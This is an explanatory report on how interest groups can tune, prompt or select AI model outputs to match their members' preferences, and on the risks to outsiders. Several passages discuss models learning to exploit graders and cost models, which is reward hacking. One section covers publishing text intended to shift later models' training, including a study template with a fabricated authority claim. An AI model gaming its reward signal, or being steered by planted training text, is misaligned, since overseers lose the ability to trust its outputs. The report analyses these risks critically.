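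Provider tuning also makes over-optimisation harder to manage. OpenAI saves a version of the model at each validation step but keeps only the three with the highest average grader score. If the model has learned to exploit the grader, those three may be worse than an earlier version that OpenAI has discarded. Pausing the job saves the current version, so a customer can avoid this by pausing from time to time and asking the group's members to compare the saved versions.

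OpenAI's guide also says the method requires experts to agree on the ideal answer. The method therefore suits a union that wants correct drug doses better than one whose members disagree about strikes. If a group is divided, whoever writes the rubric decides which faction's answer counts as ideal.

OpenAI lists style among the goals the method can serve, but Microsoft (2026) advises against using it for style or tone and recommends prompts or training on example answers instead. Microsoft's advice seems safer for most groups, because members often disagree about tone and the grader's own preferences will determine the score on anything the rubric doesn't cover.

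OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. OpenAI has published this timetable:

| Date | Who can no longer start a tuning job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | Everyone else |

Customers' tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, so an organisation that tunes GPT-4.1 early that month can use the result for less than two weeks. Reinforcement fine-tuning has probably already ended in practice, because it works only with o4-mini, a small reasoning model. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini had a shut-off date in 2026, and the model no longer appears among OpenAI's upcoming retirements.

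OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. That is long enough for an organisation to prepare a replacement if it has kept its comparisons and its predictor, which remain usable after the model is retired. If it has kept only a tuned model and a rubric written for one grader, it will have to redo much more.

Microsoft plans to let customers keep using tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until October 14, 2027, nine months after OpenAI's date. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini and GPT-5. Microsoft (2026) moved GPT-5 tuning out of preview in May, though customers still need approval. The service pauses a job once it has cost $5,000, which protects a small organisation from an unexpected bill.

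Microsoft is also developing an *endpoint grader*, which sends each answer to an address the customer chooses and gets a score back. An organisation could run its trained predictor at that address. So far, Microsoft offers the grader only in a private preview and has not published the technical details.

Amazon's service is the best fit for a trained predictor. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, customers tuning Amazon's own Nova models can supply the reward through a Lambda function, a small program that Amazon runs on demand. The function receives the conversation and returns a score. It can call outside services, including a predictor on the organisation's own server, to score each answer. Customers without a predictor can use a language model as the judge, as they can with OpenAI and Microsoft.

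AWS recommends keeping scores on a stable scale, which a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't do, because its scores may be off by a different amount for every prompt. The organisation can fix this by comparing each new answer *y* with an answer *y*₀ that the untuned model gave to the same prompt:

$$R(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big)$$

The result is the predicted probability, from 0 to 1, that a member would prefer the new answer. The customer can store *y*₀ with each prompt because Amazon passes such extra data to the function. Using a probability fixes the scale but doesn't correct the predictor's errors, so over-optimisation is still possible.

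### Selecting among a closed model's answers

Best-of-*n* selection needs only ordinary access to the closed model. The organisation doesn't have to share the predictor or the members' judgements with the provider, and it can use the same predictor with models from several companies.

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long, with separate prices for tokens the model reads and tokens it writes. If every answer is a separate request, the cost of one selected answer is

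$$C=n\,\big[p_{\text{in}}L_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{out}}L_{\text{out}}+p_{\text{score}}(L_{\text{in}}+L_{\text{out}})\big]$$

where *L*_in and *L*_out are the lengths of the prompt and the answer, *p*_in and *p*_out are the provider's prices per token, and *p*_score is what the predictor costs to run per token.

Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer 500, the provider charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and the predictor costs $0.10 per million tokens to run. A single unscored answer costs 0.7 cents, while generating 16 answers and picking the best costs 11.4 cents. A helpline that answers 100,000 messages a month would pay about $11,400 instead of $700. The predictor accounts for about 2% of the larger bill.

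Choosing from four answers would cost about $2,900 a month. In the earlier example of over-optimisation, four answers gave nearly three quarters of the largest possible gain, which makes four reasonable for a busy service. Reasoning models cost more, because providers generally also charge for the text the model writes before its answer. Selection also makes users wait, since the predictor can't compare the answers until the model has finished them all.

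Generating more answers costs more and can also make the result worse. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six open reward models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. One small language model solved 51% of a set of maths problems with a single attempt. When the reward model Starling-7B picked from four attempts, the figure rose to 53.8%, but it fell to 50.2% with 16 attempts and 47% with 64. Guo and colleagues could see the decline immediately because maths problems have right answers, whereas an organisation selecting press releases would have to ask its members whether the selections had got worse.

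Guo and colleagues' own predictor needs far less compute. It has at most about 300,000 parameters and uses the language model's activations as input instead of its text. On the same maths problems, it averaged 57.5%, against 52.9% for the best of the six. Providers of closed models don't normally give customers access to activations. A variant uses the scores the model assigns to each possible next token, but only some providers make those available.

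The provider still determines which answers the predictor can choose from. If a model always refuses a request or always gives the same advice, selection can't help. Hackenburg and colleagues found that selecting replies for persuasiveness helped much less with companies' models than with open ones, possibly because a company's model tends to give similar answers to the same request. If the provider replaces the model, the predictor will still run, but it was trained on judgements of the old model's answers, so members should judge a sample of the new model's answers.

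### Turning comparisons into written instructions

An organisation can also use its members' comparisons to write better instructions. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) turn about 20 comparisons into a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each user's message. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and works with any model that accepts a system prompt.

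A language model reads the comparisons and proposes rules that would explain them, such as preferring answers that admit uncertainty. The system merges similar rules, tests them on other comparisons and ranks them by how often they apply and how accurately they predict the preferred answer. Another language model then combines the best rules into a prompt of 150 to 300 words.

Krishnan and colleagues tested this on seven datasets, including code, maths and therapists' replies. They compared an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, in three versions: untuned, with the learned instructions, and after DPO on about 1,000 comparisons. A language model judged the answers:

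| Dataset | Instructions beat untuned model | DPO beat untuned model | Instructions beat DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | 66% | 71% | 83% |
| Maths | 78% | 79% | 75% |
| Therapists' replies | 84% | 81% | 71% |
| General helpfulness | 55% | 70% | 58% |
| Average of all seven | 70% | 71% | 75% |

The last column, which Krishnan and colleagues emphasise, fits poorly with the other two. If instructions and DPO each beat the untuned model about 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they would win about equally often against each other. The judge instead preferred the instructions three times out of four. Its preferences were also cyclic on 13–25% of prompts (A over B, B over C and C over A). The results are better evidence that 20 comparisons can match a basic version of DPO than that they can beat it.

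The method did worst on general helpfulness, where requests vary too much for a short set of rules to cover. Using up to 50 comparisons did not help. A union's chatbot might have the same problem if it handles everything from overtime pay to grief. Separate instructions for each subject might then work better.

The wording matters. In an earlier test on the therapy data, a flowing description built from 20 random comparisons beat DPO 60% of the time, while a numbered list of the same rules beat it 11% of the time. Choosing comparisons by the quality of their answers generally did worse than picking them at random. An organisation should therefore try several versions rather than assume that an accurate list of its members' preferences will work.

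None of the datasets comes from a group with unusual opinions. Most people want code that works, and the judge could usually recognise the better answer without seeing the rules. Showing it the rules raised its average accuracy on five datasets only from 77% to 81%. If the nurses' union differs from general opinion on one comparison in ten, a random sample of 20 will contain two such comparisons on average, with a 12% chance of containing none. The union should make sure that its 20 include some comparisons on which it differs from general opinion, but the rest can be random.

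The union could use a trained predictor to help choose between sets of instructions for the model. It might generate answers to 50 prompts under each of 20 sets and keep the set whose answers have the highest average score. The 1,000 answers would cost about $7 at the example prices, and the union would pay this once instead of paying for extra answers to every message. Krishnan and colleagues did not test this, and members should compare answers from the chosen set with answers from the original instructions before the union uses it.

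Members can read, amend and vote on 300 words of instructions, which they can't do with a reward model. But Krishnan and colleagues warn that readable rules can give a false sense of security, because the model may not follow them. Users can also override a model's instructions more easily than its training. The provider's own rules and training still apply, so an organisation can't count on a closed model to do something its provider has trained it to refuse.

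Learned instructions are a sensible starting point for an organisation that can't tune a model. At the example prices, they add less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each answer. If they aren't enough, the organisation can add selection.

### Moving to an open model

With an open model, the organisation can use its predictor as the reward, choose the KL penalty and keep every version of the policy. If it has a copy of the weights, no company can retire the model. The organisation doesn't need its own graphics processors. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* describes the same kind of custom reward function for open models as for Nova.

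The disadvantages are that the best open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, and that the organisation has to maintain the model itself. Before switching, a union should therefore compare the tuned open model with the closed model it would otherwise use, with instructions and perhaps selection added, and not just with the untuned open model.

Some organisations may want to train an open model on a closed model's best answers. The large providers' terms have generally forbidden customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A union's helpline barely competes with ChatGPT, but the wording of these terms varies and can change, so the union should check the current terms before it collects any data.

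The terms may matter even if members do all the judging, because preference data contains the answers as well as the rankings. The union can largely avoid this problem by sampling the answers from the open model it plans to tune. This also gives better data, because the predictor learns from answers like the ones it will score.

### Publishing text that developers may train on

The last route needs no access to a model. Developers train language models on text from the web, so an organisation can publish material that it hopes will influence later models. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that studies how models reason about animals, has tested which kinds of writing have the most effect.

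For *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. The two passages in a pair covered the same scene but differed in one of ten features, such as whether the language was moral ("cruelty") or procedural ("contamination risk"). For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a small open model on 100 passages that had it and another copy on 100 that didn't, and repeated this five times with different random seeds.

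The researchers tested the models on 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer favoured animal welfare, and the other acknowledged the welfare concern but reached a different conclusion. Both used nearly the same vocabulary about animals. This matters because in an earlier version of the experiment, the models had learned words about animal welfare rather than a position on it, so two strong effects almost disappeared once the researchers matched the vocabulary of the training passages.

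The table shows how much more the models trained with each feature favoured the pro-welfare answer. A difference of 0.1 means the pro-welfare answer's relative probability rose by about 10% per token.

| Feature | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
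| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Immediate present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Concrete detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Nine features had significant effects on Llama and six on Mistral. With ten tests per model, some results can look significant by chance. All nine Llama results would remain significant under a stricter threshold that corrects for this, but only two or three of the Mistral results would. Certainty and hedging are near opposites, so it is odd that hedging clearly affected Mistral while certainty had almost no effect.

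Brazilek and Dunn advise writers to assert a position rather than describe a scene. But both models already favoured the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions before any tuning, and most of the training made Llama favour it less. Llama's preference score fell from 0.77 to 0.69 after training on confident passages and to 0.50 after training on tentative ones. So in several cases, the recommended style still weakened the preference, but by less than the alternative did.

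The advice may also conflict with accuracy. The researchers recommend "The animals suffer" over "The animals may suffer", but for some species the second sentence summarises the evidence better. An organisation's own predictor won't resolve this, because it predicts what members like rather than how a passage will affect a model trained on it. Members might well prefer vivid, concrete descriptions, even though these weakened the pro-welfare preference in both models.

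Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared two formats for teaching a model compassion towards animals. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as reports and policy papers, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They scored both on 26 questions about animals, then trained both on ordinary examples that had nothing to do with animals:

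| Stage | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| After training on animal material | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 ordinary examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 ordinary examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on the documents gave a large advantage at first, but it disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. The initial gap is also hard to interpret, because the model trained on documents learned from 27 times as much text. The later rise in both scores suggests that the test partly measures how well a model answers questions in general.

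Another of their experiments, which was better controlled, compared a model trained on animal documents with one trained on documents about urban density produced in the same way. The first scored 55.7% and the second 44.8%, so the subject does matter, at least before much further training. All the scores come from a language model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the researchers had not checked against people. It also wrote the documents, so it may have favoured a model trained on them.

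No organisation could honestly publish documents like these. One template began with the claim that "Recent Berkeley research" had found that AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities, and the system filled in other institutions from a list. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found appeals to authority especially effective, but an advocacy group would need real findings to cite. Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not test whether honest documents would work as well.

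The effects would probably be much weaker on large closed models. In these experiments, that stage of training used only the animal text. The document study used about 5 million tokens, which would be one in every two million tokens of a 10-trillion-token training set. A developer might also filter the text out or remove near-copies of it. Several effects in the passage study were much smaller on the 7-billion-parameter model than on the 1-billion-parameter model, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

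The effects of published text might last longer than the 5,000-example result suggests. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite work by Tice and colleagues, who added documents about well-behaved AI to a model's original training and found that the effects survived later tuning. Published text would usually enter at that early stage too. But Tice and colleagues controlled what went into the training data, which an organisation publishing on the web can't do.

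An organisation also couldn't easily tell whether its publishing had influenced later models. It could ask a closed model the same questions before and after an update, but the provider would have changed many other things too. Publishing accurate material is still worthwhile if people will read it, but any influence on later models is too uncertain to justify making the material less useful to those readers.

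## Effects on people outside the group

A chatbot trained for a nurses' union may also answer patients, and an animal charity may use its model to write leaflets for people who eat meat. The patients and meat eaters supplied none of the judgements used to train the preference predictor, so training protects their interests only where the group's members care about them.

### Why a group might want its own model

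*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) includes steerable pluralism, such as a model tuned to one group, among the ways to serve people with different values. A group that tunes a model to its own judgements gets one it can endorse, instead of one that strangers tuned for it.

General models are also biased, as defenders of a group's model can point out. InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors, and Elle's general reward models matched some demographic groups better than others. But a group's model can lean much further. Suppose the public divides evenly on a question, and a general model argues for one side 55% of the time while a group's model does so 95% of the time. The group's model is then nine times as far from an even split. The general model's bias is a good reason to give nurses a model that suits them, but it doesn't show that the nurses' model is harmless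 to patients who use it.

Averaging people's preferences can also serve everybody badly. Gerard and Volkova give the example of a question about weight loss, which needs different answers in a medical advice forum, a peer support community and an academic discussion. They add that ordinary preference training leaves out communities that lack the money or institutions to collect ratings, and that asking outsiders to define good behaviour for such a community risks misrepresenting it.

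A general model could instead present several views. Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question, or one answer that combines them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this. A voter who wants to understand a nurses' strike would probably be better off with that model than with one trained to satisfy the nurses' union.

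An Overton pluralistic model responds with a survey of reasonable opinions, which can't serve as a union's press release, and somebody has to decide which opinions are reasonable. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable. Many people would put the abolition of animal farming outside that range, so this kind of model could leave out some of the people with the most reason to want a model of their own.

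When a union uses its model to write a leaflet under the union's name, this is similar to paying a press officer to argue for it, as groups have always done, but faster. The comparison is much weaker when the model runs a chatbot that patients believe is neutral.

### What members and outsiders stand to lose

Hannah Rose Kirk and three co-authors warn in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models* (2024) that models fitted to individuals could reinforce people's biases and polarise society. A model fitted to a group could do the same. For example, a member who asks the union's chatbot whether a strike will succeed may get the answer that members like best.

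The union could reply that its members already read its newsletter and that it can tell its judges to reward candour. Telling them this might help, although OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that ratings can favour agreeable answers. There is little evidence on whether users' own views harden. Zhao and colleagues, for example, measured how tuning to a group changed the models but did not measure the effect on people who read the answers.

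Group models can also widen the range of views people see. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which a general model draws on several community-specific models and another model merges their contributions. The union's model could be one of the community-specific models in such a system.

A predictor can also help outsiders manipulate the group. If it accurately predicts which messages young nurses approve of, a hospital company could use it to find the anti-union message they would object to least. A union that publishes its predictor makes this easier, but outsiders can't check a predictor that is kept secret. The union could instead let auditors submit texts for scoring without giving them a copy of the predictor.

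Undisclosed advocacy is a danger whether or not a model has been tuned. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The operators disguised their Russian origins. Their website carried copied and misattributed academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that cast Russia in a favourable light. The campaign seems to have reached few people. It was deceptive because it hid who was behind it. A union that signs its leaflets is doing something quite different, but it would come much closer if it paid for a chatbot called "Patient Helper" without putting its name to it.

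A group's budget also limits what it can learn with these methods. A meat producers' association can use the same methods as an animal charity, perhaps with a hundred times the budget. Predicting approval is fairly cheap, since a group can start with 500 comparisons and a small open model. Predicting persuasion costs far more, because measuring a text's effect takes many readers. A rich association could therefore learn what changes the public's mind, while a poor charity would have to share tests with others to learn more than what its own members like.

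The hardest objection concerns people who can be harmed by a model's answers but have no say in its training. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade et al., 2025) compares training to a contract in which a principal, such as a developer, offers a reward and an agent, the model, acts to earn it. The contract is always incomplete, because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation. But even a complete contract between the nurses' union and its model would not by itself protect patients, because they are not a party to it. If nurses approve of answers that play down a colleague's mistake, a model trained to satisfy them can harm the patient even when the reward model predicts their approval perfectly.

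Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide whose feedback counts and how to combine it. If being affected by a chatbot gives someone a claim to be heard, patients have a strong claim when it gives them medical advice.

Training should protect outsiders from particular harms, such as dangerous advice, deception and abuse, while leaving the group free to argue for its opinions. If outsiders could vote on everything the group publishes, meat producers would rate every animal charity's leaflet badly, and with enough votes they could stop the charity from saying anything.

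### Writing limits into the training objective

A developer can build such protections into training as *constraints*. The policy earns as much of the group's reward as it can while each kind of harm stays below a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_G(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c_k(x,y)\big]\le d_k\ \text{ for every } k$$

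Here *r_G* is the group's reward model, *c_k* measures harm number *k*, and *d_k* is the most of that harm the organisation will accept on average. Training usually handles these limits by giving each harm a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ_k:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[r_G(x,y)-\sum_k\lambda_k\big(c_k(x,y)-d_k\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

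After each batch of answers, the developer measures the average harm *ĉ_k* and adjusts the price, with η setting the size of the step:

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta(\hat c_k-d_k)\big)$$

The weight given to harm rises while harm exceeds its limit and falls when harm drops below it. An advantage over adding two scores with fixed weights is that the organisation doesn't have to decide how much approval would justify one harmful answer. It only has to set a limit in units people understand, such as one dangerous answer in 1,000.

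Dai, Pan and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on separate judgements of harmlessness. Comparisons alone don't show where safe answers end and unsafe ones begin, so the judges also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, which let the cost model use zero as the boundary.

Suppose a parent asks an animal charity's chatbot whether a baby can eat a vegan diet. The table gives three possible answers, the group's reward for each, and the share of parents each would dangerously mislead. The last two columns subtract λ times the risk from the reward.

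| Answer | Group's reward | Risk | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, start today" | 3.0 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 2.10 |
| "Yes, with supplements and a dietitian's help" | 2.4 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.25 |
| "Ask your doctor" | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With no limit on risk, the first answer scores highest. It still scores highest at λ = 2, but its risk of 0.30 is well above a limit of 0.10, so λ is increased. Once λ passes 2.4, the second answer scores highest. The charity still recommends the diet, and the parent also learns how to follow it safely.

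The limit applies only to the average risk, so it still allows some dangerous answers. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy under these rules gives the dangerous answer 20% of the time and the second answer 80%, for an average risk of exactly 0.10. A charity that wants to prevent this needs to cap the risk of every answer. With best-of-*n* selection, it can discard every draft whose predicted risk is above the cap, then pick the remaining draft that members would like best. If half of all drafts pass, four drafts will all fail about 6% of the time, and the charity can send those questions to a person.

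An average can also hide a high risk to one group of users. If 5% of users are parents of babies and the chatbot misleads 60% of them but nobody else, the average risk is only 3%. The charity should set a separate risk limit for each kind of user the chatbot could seriously harm.

The cost model is itself a predictor, so the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Its predictions also depend on who judged the harm. Members who admire a diet may overlook its risks, so the charity should ask dietitians and parents instead. The down-weighting in Oh and colleagues' method is no substitute for the cost model, because it discounts opinions far from the mainstream whether or not they would harm anyone.

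### Accuracy, disclosure and outside audits

Optimising for persuasion can make a model less accurate, so a group that does this should also limit the number of false claims per answer. If the group instead requires at least 95% of claims to be true, a model can meet the requirement by adding trivial truths. For example, an answer with seven true claims and three false ones scores 70%. Adding 50 trivial truths raises the score to 95% but leaves all three false claims in place.

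Neither rule catches an answer that misleads by leaving things out. A leaflet that lists a vaccine's real side effects but omits any mention of the disease it prevents can mislead readers without containing a false sentence. To catch such omissions, the organisation could give checkers a short list of facts that any answer on the subject must include.

Disclosure lets outsiders allow for the group's views. Stańczak and colleagues list standard documents, such as model cards and datasheets, as one means of outside oversight. A useful document would name the group and whoever paid for the work, and state how many people judged the texts and how the organisation chose those people. It should also say whether language models supplied any of the ratings, and whether the predictor learned to predict people's approval of a text or the text's measured effects. Open Paws' users would need these details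 to interpret its scores.

Most people who talk to the chatbot won't see a document on a website, so the chatbot should also identify the group when a conversation starts. But anyone can copy an answer and pass it on without that notice. Disclosure also does little to help someone who urgently needs correct medical advice and can't discount a bad answer.

An audit by non-members can find problems that members don't notice or don't mind. Patients could compare the union's model with the untuned one, without knowing which is which. The auditors should also vary who seems to be asking, for example by sending the same question as a nurse, a patient and a hospital manager.

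Checking only whether a model's answers are correct may not show which values it applies. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of language models making decisions for organisations, found that in one area, models reached similar accuracy even though some followed an organisation's decision process much better than others. Two models can therefore agree on ordinary cases while applying different values, so auditors need cases where those values lead to different answers.

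Auditors have to check many answers to detect rare harms. If they read 300 randomly chosen answers and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a helpline that answers 100,000 messages a month would give 1,000 dangerous answers in that time. Auditors should therefore spend much of their time on subjects where a bad answer would do the most damage.

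### Providers' rules on partisan and persuasive models

A group that uses a closed model also has to follow the provider's rules. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and now organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

Customers can still have a model that takes their side if they explicitly ask for it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively unless users or developers request a particular perspective, and should not adopt one just because it expects people to like it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), most rules are defaults that customers can change, with firm limits only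 where people need protection.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out "red lines", one of which commits the company not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old one and found the red lines unchanged. He also found the order of authority fundamentally the same, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's.

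The 2025 edition also has a rule on politics that no customer can override. The model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is general, but it may not write material designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group. For example, it may not write a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The model should refuse tailored persuasion even when users describe themselves and ask it to change their minds, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. The wording may have changed since, but the rule is still a good guide to what OpenAI means by targeting.

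The rule restricts whom a message targets but not whose opinions it expresses. It would allow a model that argues as a trade unionist, but not one that exploits young voters' money worries to turn them against the government. A predictor trained on a group's judgements could help with either.

Usage policies are another obstacle. The Model Spec's 2025 edition notes that OpenAI's separate policies prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including political messages at scale. A union that used GPT to write a letter lobbying for a law on hospital staffing could have broken those policies, even though the Model Spec would have allowed the letter. Anthropic narrowed its rules in September 2025, dropping its general ban on campaign and lobbying content but keeping bans on deception and on targeting voters. These policies change often, so a group should read the current ones before it builds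 a campaign around a closed model.

Models don't reliably follow the rules either. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models. For its main results, it used each provider's own model to judge whether answers met that provider's published rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 84% on Anthropic's rules. These models are now old, but OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the new Model Spec.

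In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and stopped treating persuasion as a risk to test for before release, relying instead on its terms of service. Experts disagreed about this approach. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception seemed a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. Another researcher thought it reasonable to rely on the terms, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Enforcing terms lets a provider judge real conduct, as OpenAI did with the Russian accounts. But the provider usually acts after people have seen the material, and it can't ban anyone from an open model they already have.

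### Laws on disclosure and ideological tuning

Disclosure laws mostly require people to reveal that a message comes from a machine or who paid for it. From August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious. Publishers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A union whose press officer edits its leaflets would therefore not need to label them.

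A chatbot can comply with EU and California disclosure laws without revealing whose judgements trained it. EU rules that took effect in October 2025 require political advertisements to identify their sponsor. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to influence a purchase or a vote.

The United States government has gone further for the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Developers of these models may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

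A model tuned to a political group's approval would probably fail that test if the developer hid the tuning. But under the executive order, officials must let sellers meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. This comes close to a duty to reveal whose judgements shaped a model, though it doesn't apply to sales to private customers. A president can change the order without Congress, so anyone selling a tuned model to an agency should check the current contract terms.
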